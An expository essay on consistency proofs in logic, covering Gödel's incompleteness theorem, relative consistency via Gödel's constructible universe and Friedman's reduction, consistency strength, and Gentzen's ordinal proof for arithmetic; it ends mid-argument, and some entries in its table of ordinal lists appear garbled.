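# What Relative Consistency Proofs from Stronger Theories Justify

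## What a consistency proof is and why it needs outside assumptions

A consistency proof is a mathematical proof that a formal theory never yields a contradiction. David Hilbert made such proofs the centre of his work on the foundations of mathematics in the 1920s. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory with a reasonable amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Five years later, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using one assumption that goes beyond it. Logicians accept that Gentzen's proof is correct but still disagree about how much it should reassure someone who doubts arithmetic.

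Such people are rare, but *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow 2018) describes two. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky explained why two of the standard proofs didn't convince him, and said he seriously suspected that a contradiction in arithmetic might be found some day. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found a contradiction in a much weaker theory. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error and Nelson withdrew the claim, but he continued to call the consistency of arithmetic "an open problem".

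### Theories and derivations

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules in a formal language. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a given string of symbols is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, and a theorem is the last formula of a derivation. The derivation below proves that 1 is not 2. "S" means "the successor of", so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2.

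1. ¬ 0 = S0 (axiom: zero is not a successor)
2. S0 = SS0 → 0 = S0 (axiom: numbers with the same successor are equal)
3. (S0 = SS0 → 0 = S0) → (¬ 0 = S0 → ¬ S0 = SS0) (axiom of logic)
4. ¬ 0 = S0 → ¬ S0 = SS0 (from 2 and 3)
5. ¬ S0 = SS0 (from 1 and 4)

The proof uses only one rule, modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Someone who didn't know what the symbols meant could check the whole proof.

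A theory is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every formula, so an inconsistent theory of arithmetic proves 0 = 1. To show that a theory of arithmetic is consistent, it is therefore enough to show that the theory does not prove 0 = 1.

Three theories come up throughout this report. The weakest is primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA. It has no quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"), but it has defining equations for every function built up by simple recursion. For example, one of its axioms is x^(Sy) = x^y × x, the second of the two equations that define exponentiation. PRA also has induction, but only for quantifier-free properties. A computation can settle whether such a property holds for any given number.

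Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its characteristic axiom is full induction:

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → ∀x φ(x)

If 0 has the property φ, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such induction axiom for every formula φ in its language, however many quantifiers φ contains. Some of these formulas express properties that no computer program can decide, and Voevodsky's unease began with induction on those properties.

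ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is the usual foundation for all of mathematics. Its axiom of infinity provides an infinite set, one that contains the empty set and, for every member x, also contains x ∪ {x}. Without this axiom, ZFC has the same proof-theoretic strength as PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. When statements are translated between the theories' languages, PA proves everything that PRA proves, and ZFC proves everything that PA proves.

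### Turning "T is consistent" into arithmetic

Consistency is a fact about strings of symbols, but the language of PA refers only to numbers, so Gödel coded the strings as numbers. For example, we can assign 1, 2 and 3 to the symbols 0, = and S, and use these numbers as exponents on successive primes. The formula 0 = S0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ × 7¹ = 15,750, and factoring that number recovers the formula. A derivation is a list of formulas, so it can be coded as a single number in the same way, with the formulas' codes as exponents. Other codes would work equally well, provided one can convert mechanically in both directions.

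Checking a derivation is a mechanical job, and so is checking whether the number x codes a derivation, in a theory T, of the formula with code y. Arithmetic can express that relation by a formula, Prf_T(x, y). The consistency sentence for T is then

Con(T): ∀x ¬Prf_T(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)

where ⌜0 = 1⌝ stands for the code of 0 = 1. In words: no number codes a derivation of a contradiction in T. Con(T) is a universal checkable sentence (logicians write Π1), meaning that it attributes to every number a property which computation can check for each number. If Con(T) is false, a patient enough search will find the counterexample. If it is true, no amount of searching will ever settle the matter, and one needs a proof.

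That proof must be carried out in some theory, called the metatheory, which may be weaker than the theory under study, stronger than it, or the same theory. PRA is strong enough to prove routine facts about formulas and derivations.

Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, gives a short consistency proof for the part of arithmetic without variables or quantifiers. The axioms are formulas like lines 1 and 2 above and the usual equations for addition and multiplication. Every term has a value, which one finds by counting, adding and multiplying. Every equation is therefore true or false, and truth tables determine whether compound formulas are true. All the axioms are true, and modus ponens preserves truth. So, by induction on the length of the derivation, every line of every derivation is true, and the false formula ¬ 0 = 0 never appears. The metatheory needs only some calculation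 and induction over a property that one can check.

The argument fails for sentences with quantifiers, because nobody can check every number to find out whether "for every x there is a y such that…" is true. In ZFC, the natural numbers form a single infinite set, every sentence of PA is either true or false of that set, and the axioms of PA are true of it, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem. By the normal standards of mathematics, this proves that PA is consistent, and Chow notes that much weaker axioms than ZFC would suffice. He also points out that the argument assumes, beyond the definition of PA, that formulas with arbitrarily long alternations of "for all" and "there is" express meaningful properties of numbers. Someone who doubts PA may well be doubting exactly this assumption.

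### Hilbert's aim

Hilbert wanted a consistency proof that would convince even a skeptic. In the 1890s he had shown geometry to be consistent by interpreting it in the theory of the real numbers, but that proof assumes that the theory of the real numbers is itself consistent. By 1921 L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were attacking infinitary mathematics outright, and Hilbert responded by proposing to write classical mathematics as a formal theory, whose derivations are finite strings of signs even when they seem to be about infinite objects. He would then prove that no derivation ends in a contradiction, using only what he called finitary reasoning, which deals with concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, and the operations one can perform on them, without appeal to completed infinite totalities. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, quotes his hope of disposing of the foundational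 questions "once and for all". Hilbert never said precisely what counts as finitary. William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with PRA, and this is the usual reading, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* also records a narrower proposal from Charles Parsons and a wider one from Georg Kreisel that reaches as far as PA.

The plan was to turn any derivation in the full theory into one in the safe, quantifier-free part. Zach works through the easiest case, a supposed derivation of ¬ 0 = 0 in which all the quantifier reasoning runs through a single term e. This term stands for the least number with some checkable property A, if there is one. We first replace e with 0 everywhere. If the axioms in the derivation all become true numerical statements, the short consistency proof above rules out the derivation. If one of them becomes false, some number k must have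 A while 0 lacks it. We then test the numbers up to k, find the least n that has A, and replace e with n instead. Every axiom is now true, so the same conclusion follows.

When many such terms are nested, correcting one guess can make another wrong, and the procedure has to backtrack. It still always finishes, but proving this takes a form of induction well beyond anything in the easy case. According to Zach, this induction brings the infinite back into the proof.

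### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that T does not prove Con(T), provided that T meets four conditions:

- T is consistent.
- An algorithm can recognise the axioms of T.
- T contains enough arithmetic, either directly or under translation. For the standard proofs something like PRA is enough.
- The formula for "provable in T", from which Con(T) is built, behaves like provability. Write Prov(A) for "some number codes a derivation of A in T". Then whenever T proves A, it must also prove Prov(A); T must prove that Prov(A) implies Prov(Prov(A)); and T must prove that Prov(A → B) and Prov(A) together imply Prov(B).

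The theorem fails without the last condition or a similar one, because some artificial formulas pick out the same theorems but yield a "consistency" sentence that T does prove. *Theory Abstract_Second_Goedel*, a version of the theorem for the proof-checking program Isabelle, lists all three clauses as explicit assumptions.

For the proof, Gödel constructs a sentence G for which T proves that G holds if and only if G is not provable in T. If T is consistent, it does not prove G, because a derivation of G would give T a proof of Prov(G), and hence of the negation of G. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves Con(T) → G. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), since it would then also prove G.

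The first condition is needed because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency sentence. If T meets the other three conditions, a proof of Con(T) in T would show that T is inconsistent. Even if a consistent T could prove Con(T), a doubter would gain little. Chow remarks that nobody who distrusts a system should be reassured by its proof of its own consistency. He adds that any consistency proof has to assume something, which was obvious before Gödel. Gödel's theorem limits where those assumptions can come from. If every theorem of S is also a theorem of T, then S cannot prove Con(T) either, because T would prove it too. A metatheory that proves Con(T) must therefore assume at least one thing that T cannot prove.

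Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stopped Hilbert's program in its original form. In 1931 Gödel left open whether some finitary arguments might fall outside PA and similar theories, and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays also considered this unsettled. Since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school counted as finitary all fit inside PA. If so, there is no finitary proof of Con(PA), let alone of Con(ZFC).

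A theory S can prove Con(T) without containing T, though people often conclude otherwise. Gödel's theorem requires only that S have one theorem that T lacks, and S may still lack many of T's theorems. The simplest example is PRA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, which proves Con(PA) in one line yet lacks most of PA's induction. That proof is trivial because it assumes its conclusion. Gentzen's metatheory also adds an axiom to PRA, but a far more interesting one, called induction up to ε0. It concerns certain symbols called ordinals, which extend counting past the finite, and it states that no computable sequence of them can descend forever. PRA with this axiom proves Con(PA) and does not contain PA.

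### Three meanings of "stronger"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "stronger". Calling S stronger than T may mean that S has all the theorems of T and others too, that S proves Con(T), or that S is harder to justify, so that a cautious person would accept T first. These often go together, as they do for ZFC and PA. ZFC has more theorems, it proves Con(PA), and hardly anyone finds set theory more evident than arithmetic.

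A theory can have more theorems than another without proving the other's consistency. Heyting arithmetic, or HA, has the same arithmetical axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which does not allow one to assert "A or not A" for every A. PA proves everything HA proves and more. In 1932–33 Gödel and Gentzen independently found a way to translate derivations in PA into derivations in HA. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", treats "there is" similarly, and leaves simple equations unchanged, so a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA would become a derivation of 0 = 1 in HA. Therefore, if HA is consistent, so is PA. PA can easily prove this conditional, so if it also proved Con(HA), it would prove Con(PA), contrary to Gödel's theorem. PA therefore has more theorems than HA but does not prove HA's consistency. Gentzen's metatheory, by contrast, proves Con(PA) but lacks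 many of PA's theorems.

Unlike the other two meanings, "harder to justify" depends on who is judging. Someone who finds the natural numbers and all their properties perfectly clear will accept PA at once but may want an argument before accepting induction up to ε0. Someone who is unsure that sentences with many quantifiers mean anything may find Gentzen's single principle safer, because it can be stated without them. Gentzen was hoping for a safer basis of this kind before he had his proof. In a letter of February 1933, he told Arend Heyting that the translation secures classical arithmetic for anyone who accepts the intuitionistic position, and that he believed a consistency proof for intuitionistic arithmetic was possible from "an even more evident position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory* reproduces the letter.

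Gödel's theorem implies that this position would have to include something PA cannot prove. A theory that does so can still rest on principles that a particular person finds easier to accept than PA, but the theorem does not settle whether induction up to ε0 is such a principle for anyone who really doubts PA. This leaves open what a doubter gains from a proof that needs assumptions PA lacks.

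## Outright and conditional consistency proofs

Logicians use the phrase "consistency proof" for two different results. In an outright consistency proof, a metatheory S proves that T is consistent. With ⊢ for "proves", this is

S ⊢ Con(T)

In a conditional consistency proof, often called a relative one, a weak theory W, usually PRA or PA, proves only that T is consistent if S is:

W ⊢ Con(S) → Con(T)

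In the outright proof we reason in S, using its axioms, whereas in the conditional proof we only reason about S, and the result holds even if S is inconsistent. Most conditional proofs show how to turn a derivation of a contradiction in T into one in S.

Every outright proof yields a conditional one, as long as S contains basic arithmetic. Suppose S proves Con(T) but T is inconsistent. Then some number codes a derivation of a contradiction in T. S can check that number by calculation, so S also proves that Con(T) is false, and S is inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in PRA, so PRA proves Con(S) → Con(T). An outright proof therefore establishes T's consistency as long as S is consistent, even if some of S's axioms are false. *A constructional theory of sets, parts and relations* uses a model inside a set theory X to show that its new theory is consistent if X is, so it matters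 that X be a theory whose consistency set theorists don't dispute.

The converse fails because some conditional proofs start from an S that cannot prove Con(T). Gödel's proof about the continuum hypothesis is the most famous of them. We first examine an outright proof in detail, because it and Gödel's proof both use models but differ at one step.

### The natural numbers as a model of PA

The standard outright proof of Con(PA) takes place in ZFC and has four steps.

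1. The axiom of infinity gives a smallest set N that contains 0 and contains the successor of each of its members.
2. ZFC defines what it means for a sentence of PA to be true of N, starting from the simplest sentences. An equation is true if both sides have the same value. "A and B" is true if A and B both are. "For every x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every n in N.
3. The axioms of PA are true of N. Only induction needs an argument. If φ(0) is true, and φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is, ZFC forms the set of all n for which φ(n) is true. That set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. N is the smallest such set, so every number is in it.
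4. The rules of logic lead from true sentences only to true sentences. Every theorem of PA is therefore true, and 0 = 1 is not a theorem.

Apart from the quantifiers, this is the same argument as the short proof for arithmetic without variables. The difference is that the clause for "for every x" in step 2 gives no calculation for deciding whether such a statement is true. Here the proof assumes that every formula, however many quantifiers it has, is either true or false of each number. If someone derived both P and not-P in PA, and P involved an uncomputable property, there might be no way to find out which one is true of the numbers. Voevodsky's worry, as Chow reconstructs it, is that the property may then not be real at all.

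Accepting the proof does not require believing in a realm of infinite sets. Chow mentions that the logician Solomon Feferman rejected that belief and still found the argument completely convincing. In *Concerning Con(PA)*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (2015) reduces what the proof needs beyond elementary arithmetic to one predicate on the natural numbers, whose recursive definition contains a single unbounded quantifier, and one quantifier-free induction about that predicate. The predicate is in effect truth, as in step 2. PA lacks it because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

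### Gödel's constructible universe

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, the axiom that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function picking one member from each. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable (its members can be listed first, second, third and so on) or as large as the set of all real numbers. Between 1938 and 1940, Gödel showed that ZFC + CH is consistent if ZF is.

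Set theorists picture the universe of sets, V, as a series of stages numbered by the ordinals. It starts with the empty set, and each new stage contains all subsets of the stage before. Gödel defined a leaner universe, L, in which each new stage contains only those subsets that a formula can define using the sets of the previous stage. The sets in L are the constructible sets, and the axiom "V = L" says that there are no others. Paulson (2021), in *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF*, divides the proof into four tasks:

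- Define L within ZF.
- Prove in ZF that each axiom of ZF holds in L.
- Prove in ZF that V = L holds in L.
- Prove the axiom of choice from ZF + V = L. (CH needs a further proof from the same axioms.)

Most of the axioms in the second task are easy to verify. The hard one is separation, which says that the members of a given set that satisfy a formula φ form a set. To show that this set belongs to L, one finds a stage of L at which φ holds of the same sets as in the whole of L. The required set then appears at the next stage. The third task amounts to showing that building L using only sets from L yields L again.

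The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* explains the last task. If every set is constructible, we can order all sets first by the stage at which they appear, then by the length of the formula that defines them, and then by the sets the formula mentions. A choice function can then pick the first member of each set. For CH, Gödel proved that, under the same assumption, every real number, coded as a set of natural numbers, appears at a stage with a countable index. Each of these stages has countably many members, and the number of such stages is the smallest uncountable size. The set of real numbers therefore also has that size, as CH requires.

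So far these are theorems about sets. The consistency proof needs one more step, which is about derivations. To relativize a formula to L, we replace "there is an x" by "there is an x in L" and "for every x" by "for every x in L". Let Λ(x) be the formula for "x is constructible", and Λᴸ(x) its relativized version. If ZF + V = L is inconsistent, then ZF proves that some set is not constructible. *Set Theory Jottings 26. Relative Consistency of V=L* gives the rest in a few lines:

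1. ZF ⊢ ∃x ¬Λ(x) (the supposition)
2. ZF ⊢ ∃x [Λ(x) ∧ ¬Λᴸ(x)] (the derivation of line 1, relativized to L)
3. ZF ⊢ ∀x [Λ(x) → Λᴸ(x)] (from the third task)

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so ZF is inconsistent. We get line 2 by replacing each axiom of ZF in the derivation of line 1 with the proof, from the second task, that the axiom holds in L. The logical steps need only small repairs. For example, when the old derivation passes from "for every x, φ(x)" to φ(y), the new one must first establish that y is in L. If y is arbitrary, Paulson replaces it with the empty set, which is in L.

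PRA can verify all this because the argument never assumes that L exists or that anything is true in it. It is only about a program that turns one string of symbols into another. ZF has infinitely many separation axioms, and each needs its own proof that it holds in L, but a single algorithm writes all of those proofs. The program can be defined in PRA, which proves, by induction on the length of the derivation, that its output obeys the rules of ZF. Someone who believes in no infinite sets can follow that proof.

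Gödel remarked that a contradiction in basic set theory "could actually be constructed" from a contradiction in the larger theory. According to Paulson, Gödel could have had an easier proof by turning any set that is a model of ZF into a model of ZFC, but then he could not have made that remark. Paulson used the proof-checking program Isabelle to verify the theorems about L. He left out the final step, the inference from a contradiction in one theory to a contradiction in the other, because it concerns derivations in ZF and he was working inside ZF.

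Unlike N, L does not give an outright consistency proof. N is a set, so ZFC can define truth in N. L is too big to be a set, and Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth for the universe as a whole. For each axiom of ZFC + CH, ZF can prove that it holds in L, but ZF cannot state that they all do and conclude that no contradiction follows. Gödel's second theorem also rules out an outright proof in ZF, because if ZF proved Con(ZFC + CH), it would also prove Con(ZF), which is possible only if ZF is inconsistent.

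In 1963 Paul Cohen used a new method called forcing to prove the companion result that if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the negation of CH. Someone who trusts ZF has no reason to expect a contradiction from assuming either CH or its negation.

### Reducing PA to everyday analysis

These results don't help someone who doubts arithmetic, because they start from ZF. But Harvey Friedman's reduction starts from principles that working mathematicians use without question. The main one, BWQ, is a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem: every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence in which any two terms from the nth onward differ by less than 1/n.

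The other ingredient is a base theory called RCA₀, about numbers and sets of numbers, which roughly captures computable mathematics. RCA₀ can't prove Con(PA). Chow explains that BWQ adds sets that no computer can produce, such as the set of all programs that eventually halt. The construction is short:

- At stage s, add up 1/2^(k+1) for every k up to s such that program number k has halted within s steps. These sums form a computable sequence of rationals between 0 and 1 that never decreases.
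- BWQ provides a subsequence that settles down at the rate just given.
- To decide whether program k ever halts, look at term number n = 2^(k+1) of the subsequence. If the program hasn't halted by that stage, it never will. Halting later would raise some later term by at least 1/2^(k+1), which is 1/n, and no later term differs by that much.

"Program k halts" means that there is a stage at which it has halted, so BWQ has given us a set defined by a property with one unbounded quantifier. Repeating the argument for programs that can check membership in this set handles two quantifiers, and further repetitions handle any finite number, so every arithmetical formula defines a set of numbers. Since RCA₀ already has induction for sets, all of PA's induction axioms follow, and any contradiction provable in PA is also provable in RCA₀ + BWQ.

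Friedman called the argument's reliance on RCA₀ its obvious weakness. In a 2011 message quoted in *Regarding consistency of PA*, he replaced RCA₀ with about fifteen well-known mathematical facts. An inconsistency in PA would then lead directly to a refutation of those facts together with the principle about subsequences. According to Chow, Friedman announced a version over a deliberately minimal base theory, SRM, but had not formally published it by 2018.

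The reduction is conditional and cannot be made outright. Friedman points out that RCA₀ + BWQ does not prove Con(PA), because it is equivalent to ACA₀, whose arithmetical theorems are exactly those of PA. His argument is aimed at people who find ordinary mathematics unobjectionable but regard PA's induction scheme as a logician's extravagance. It won't move someone who distrusts infinite sets or uncomputable sequences, since BWQ involves both. Chow (2015), in *Concerning Con(PA)*, describes another way to resist the argument. A formalist may say "yes" to BWQ in conversation and mean only that ZFC proves it. When shown the reduction to Con(PA), the formalist can reply that they accepted only the existence of a derivation, not BWQ itself. I think that reply is available, but it has a serious drawback, because it applies equally to nearly every theorem of analysis.

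The table compares what the two forms require and deliver.

| Proof | What the reader must trust | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Outright: S proves Con(T) | That S is consistent | T is consistent |
| Example: ZFC proves Con(PA) | That ZFC is consistent, or just that every arithmetical formula is true or false of each number | PA is consistent |
| Conditional: W proves Con(S) → Con(T) | W | A contradiction in T would give one in S; nothing about whether S is consistent |
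| Example: PRA proves Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC + CH) | PRA | Adding choice and CH to a consistent ZF creates no contradiction |
| Example: Friedman's reduction of PA | A weak theory of derivations | A contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in everyday analysis |

To conclude from a conditional proof that T is consistent, a reader must also believe that S is consistent. The advantage of a conditional proof is that S can be a theory the reader already accepts, no stronger than T, whereas an outright proof always needs an S that proves something T cannot.

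### Consistency strength

Conditional proofs let logicians rank theories by consistency strength. T is at most as strong as S if a weak base theory proves Con(S) → Con(T). If it also proves the reverse, the two are equiconsistent. ZF, ZFC, ZFC + CH and ZFC with the negation of CH are all equiconsistent. PA is equiconsistent with Heyting arithmetic, by the double-negation translation, and with RCA₀ + BWQ.

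*The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* (Meadows, 2025) uses PA and PA + Con(PA) to illustrate why the base theory has to be weak. ZFC proves that both theories are consistent. It therefore proves the conditional "if PA is consistent, so is PA + Con(PA)", because it proves the consequent. If ZFC were the base theory, any two theories it proves consistent would count as equally strong. PA does not prove the conditional, because if it did, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

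Assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal makes ZFC much stronger. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size κ that the usual ways of making bigger sets cannot reach from below. Any set with fewer than κ members has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ such sets also has fewer than κ members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* explains that if there is such a κ, then stage κ of the universe V satisfies every axiom of ZFC. Because that stage is a set, truth in it is definable, and the argument used for N and PA applies again. So ZFC + I, where I is "there is an inaccessible cardinal", proves Con(ZFC) outright.

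No conditional proof can run in the other direction, from ZFC up to ZFC + I. Suppose PRA proved

Con(ZFC) → Con(ZFC + I)

Suppose PRA proved that Con(ZFC) implies Con(ZFC + I). ZFC + I proves everything PRA does, so it would prove this conditional too. It also proves Con(ZFC), so it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The same argument works with ZFC, or even ZFC + I, in place of PRA. So if ZFC + I is consistent, deriving its consistency from that of ZFC requires a principle outside ZFC + I.

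This can make even the independence of a mathematical question depend on stronger assumptions. One example is the statement that every projective set of real numbers (one obtained from simple sets by repeatedly projecting and taking complements) has a well-defined length. The statement fails in L, so its negation is consistent with ZFC if ZF is consistent. But ZFC plus the statement is equiconsistent with ZFC + I, so nobody can prove that the statement is consistent with ZFC by assuming only that ZFC is consistent.

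The type theory of Lean, a computer proof checker that mathematicians use, is further up the same scale. It was already known to be equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that the two theories also prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Outright proofs can give lower bounds on the strength of such systems. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proves the consistency of ZF in a small part of Lean's type theory that has excluded middle but no axiom of choice. This part is stronger than one might have expected. Because it proves Con(ZF), ZF cannot prove it consistent unless ZF itself is inconsistent.

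Consistency strength does not, in general, rank theories in a single line. *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set* (2026) describes statements about whether particular programs halt that are incomparable in strength. Yet the theories that set theorists study seem to be linearly ordered, with no infinite descent. Meadows calls the evidence for this essentially empirical, since nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (2026) proves that the ordering is well behaved for one restricted class of theories.

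An axiom's place in the hierarchy of consistency strength measures how much one has to assume, but is no evidence that the assumption is safe. William Reinhardt proposed an axiom near the top, which says that there is a truth-preserving map, other than the identity, from the universe into itself. Kenneth Kunen then proved it inconsistent with ZFC. *Large infinities and definable sets* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2026) describes how set theorists test such axioms by working out their consequences. This has made set theorists more confident in some strong axioms, but according to the paper, the possibility of a contradiction "will forever remain".

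The argument that ZFC + I cannot be proved consistent relative to ZFC also applies to arithmetic. PA proves Con(PRA). If PRA proved Con(PRA) → Con(PA), PA would prove that conditional too, and therefore its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, no proof in PRA, or even in PA, can reduce PA's consistency to that of PRA, and Gentzen's consistency proof had to use a principle that PA cannot prove.

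## Gentzen's proof for arithmetic, step by step

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε0 to each derivation in PA and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Induction up to ε0 rules out such a sequence, so PA is consistent.

### Ordinals below ε0

The ordinals begin with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω·2, …, ω·3, …, ω^2, …, ω^ω, …, ω^(ω^ω) and ever taller towers of exponents. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε0.

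Set theory treats most of these ordinals as infinite sets, but Gentzen needed only names for them, and the names are finite. Every ordinal below ε0 except 0 has exactly one expression of the form

ω^α₁ + ω^α₂ + … + ω^αₙ, with α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₙ

called its Cantor normal form. The exponents are smaller ordinals with normal forms of their own, so the unpacking always comes to an end. Since ω^0 is 1, the normal form of ω·2 + 1 is ω^1 + ω^1 + ω^0. The method fails at ε0, because ω^ε0 = ε0 and the exponent would be ε0 all over again.

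Chow leaves out the ω's and just lists the exponents, each of them again as a list:

| List | Usual name |
|---|---|
| [] | 0 |
|  | 1 |
| [[], []] | 2 |
| ] | ω |
| , []] | ω + 1 |
| , ] | ω·2 |
| [[[], []]] | ω^2 |

To compare two ordinals, we read their lists from left to right until the entries differ, and the list with the greater entry at that point is the greater ordinal. If one list runs out before they differ, it is the smaller. For example, ω^2 is [[[], []]] and ω·2 + 1 is [[[]], [[]], []]. Their first entries are [[], []] and [[]]. Of these, [[]] runs out first, so it is smaller, and therefore ω·2 + 1 is smaller than ω^2, even though its list has three entries and the other has one. All of this is manipulation of brackets, and PRA can define it. Gentzen likewise told his readers that they need not think of ω as an infinite number or of "+" as addition. In his 1936 paper he had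 written the ordinals as decimal fractions.

Here is a descending sequence that starts at ω^2:

ω^2, ω·2 + 3, ω·2 + 2, ω·2 + 1, ω·2, ω + 1000, ω + 999, …, ω, 7, 6, …, 0

The sequence reaches 0 after 1,013 steps, but its starting point does not determine that number. There is no largest ordinal below ω·2, so the step down from ω·2 could land on ω + 1000 or just as well on ω + 1,000,000. After that step, the sequence has only finitely many steps left before it reaches ω or a smaller ordinal.

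The principle that no computable sequence of these ordinals descends forever is a form of induction. Suppose a checkable property P holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. If P failed for some ordinal below ε0, it would also fail for a smaller one, which a computer could find by searching, then for one smaller still, and so on forever. The principle rules out such a sequence, so P holds of every ordinal below ε0. With ω in place of ε0, this is ordinary induction on the natural numbers.

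### Sequents and the cut rule

Gentzen wrote several versions of the proof. He withdrew a first draft in 1935 after Bernays and Gödel criticized it, and introduced the ordinals in the version he published in 1936. Szabo (1967), in *Gentzen's Consistency Proofs*, translated that paper and the reworked proof of 1938. This section describes the 1938 version.

The lines of a derivation are now sequents. A sequent

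A₁, …, Aₘ ⇒ B₁, …, Bₙ

means that if all the formulas on the left hold, then at least one on the right does. The empty sequent, with nothing on either side, is a contradiction: it has no assumptions that could fail and no conclusion that could hold. A derivation is a tree. At the top are sequents that are plainly correct, such as A ⇒ A or a true numerical equation, and rules lead down from them to a single sequent at the bottom. PA is inconsistent exactly if some tree has the empty sequent at the bottom.

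Most of the logical rules introduce a symbol. If we have derived F(a) for an arbitrary a, we may write ∀x F(x) on the right. If we have used F(7) as an assumption, we may replace it on the left with the stronger assumption ∀x F(x). The cut rule is different. In the following, Γ, Δ, Σ and Π stand for any further formulas that come along unchanged:

from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and A, Σ ⇒ Π, infer Γ, Σ ⇒ Δ, Π

The cut rule works the way mathematicians use a lemma. They prove A, then use A to prove something else, and A doesn't appear in the final result. Every other rule leaves at least one formula in place, so only a cut can produce the empty sequent.

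Gentzen had already shown that in pure logic one can eliminate every cut from a derivation, which proves at once that pure logic is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) explains why this doesn't carry over to PA. The formulas in induction axioms can be as complex as one likes, and cuts on those formulas cannot be eliminated by the old method. Gentzen wrote induction as a rule (he started from 1, but 0 works equally well):

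from F(a), Γ ⇒ Δ, F(a + 1), infer F(0), Γ ⇒ Δ, F(t)

If t is a definite number, we can replace the rule by chaining together t copies of the premise, but we can't do this if t is a variable.

### The reduction

Suppose there is a derivation of the empty sequent. Gentzen's reduction works on the bottom part of the derivation, between the empty sequent and the nearest inferences that introduce a logical symbol. It first substitutes a number for each free variable there that is not an eigenvariable.

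If that part contains an induction, its t is now a definite number, say 5. Gentzen replaces the induction with five copies of its premise, leading from F(0) to F(1), from F(1) to F(2), and so on up to F(5), and joins them with four cuts.

Gentzen proves that if there is no induction, some cut must be on a formula that a logical rule introduced on both sides. Suppose the formula is ∀x F(x). On one side, the derivation proves F(a) for arbitrary a and generalizes. On the other, it applies the generalization to some number, say 7. Putting 7 for a in the proof on the first side gives F(7) directly, so we can cut on F(7), which has one fewer logical symbol. But the derivation may also use ∀x F(x) elsewhere, so the old cut has to stay. Gentzen therefore writes out the part of the derivation around the old cut twice. One copy omits the generalization, the other omits its application to 7, and a new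 cut on F(7) joins them lower down.

The new tree is often bigger than the old one, so it is far from obvious that anything has become simpler. The ordinals have to show it. Gentzen assigns them from the top of the tree down:

- Each top sequent gets 1.
- An inference that introduces a logical symbol adds 1 to the ordinal of its premise, or to the larger one if there are two premises.
- A cut adds up the ordinals of its two premises, sorting the terms of the sum by size.
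- An induction whose premise has an ordinal beginning with ω^α gets ω^(α+1).
- The level of a sequent is the number of logical symbols in the most complex cut or induction formula that is still to come below it. Whenever the level drops by one on the way down, the ordinal α becomes ω^α.

Suppose the premise of the induction up to 5 has the ordinal 3. That is ω^0 + ω^0 + ω^0, so the induction gets ω^1, or ω. After the reduction there are five copies, each with ordinal 3, and the cuts add them up to 15. This is less than ω, as the sum would be for any finite number of copies.

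In the other case, suppose that the ordinal just above a drop in level is ω + 2, so that it is ω^(ω+2) just below. Each of the two copies has lost a logical inference. If each now has ω + 1 above the drop, the new cut gives

ω^(ω+1) + ω^(ω+1) = ω^(ω+1)·2 < ω^(ω+2)

If β and γ are both less than α, then ω^β + ω^γ is less than ω^α. Gentzen therefore put the new cut below the drop in level, where the ordinals of the two copies are exponentials and their sum is still less than the original ordinal. He noted that the inequality also holds for natural numbers with 3 in place of ω, and that without the induction rule the natural numbers would suffice for the whole proof. The proof needs infinite ordinals because a single use of the induction rule covers every possible number of copies of the derivation of its premise.

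Write D for the supposed derivation, R(D) for its reduction and Ord for the assignment of ordinals. Then

Ord(D) > Ord(R(D)) > Ord(R(R(D))) > …

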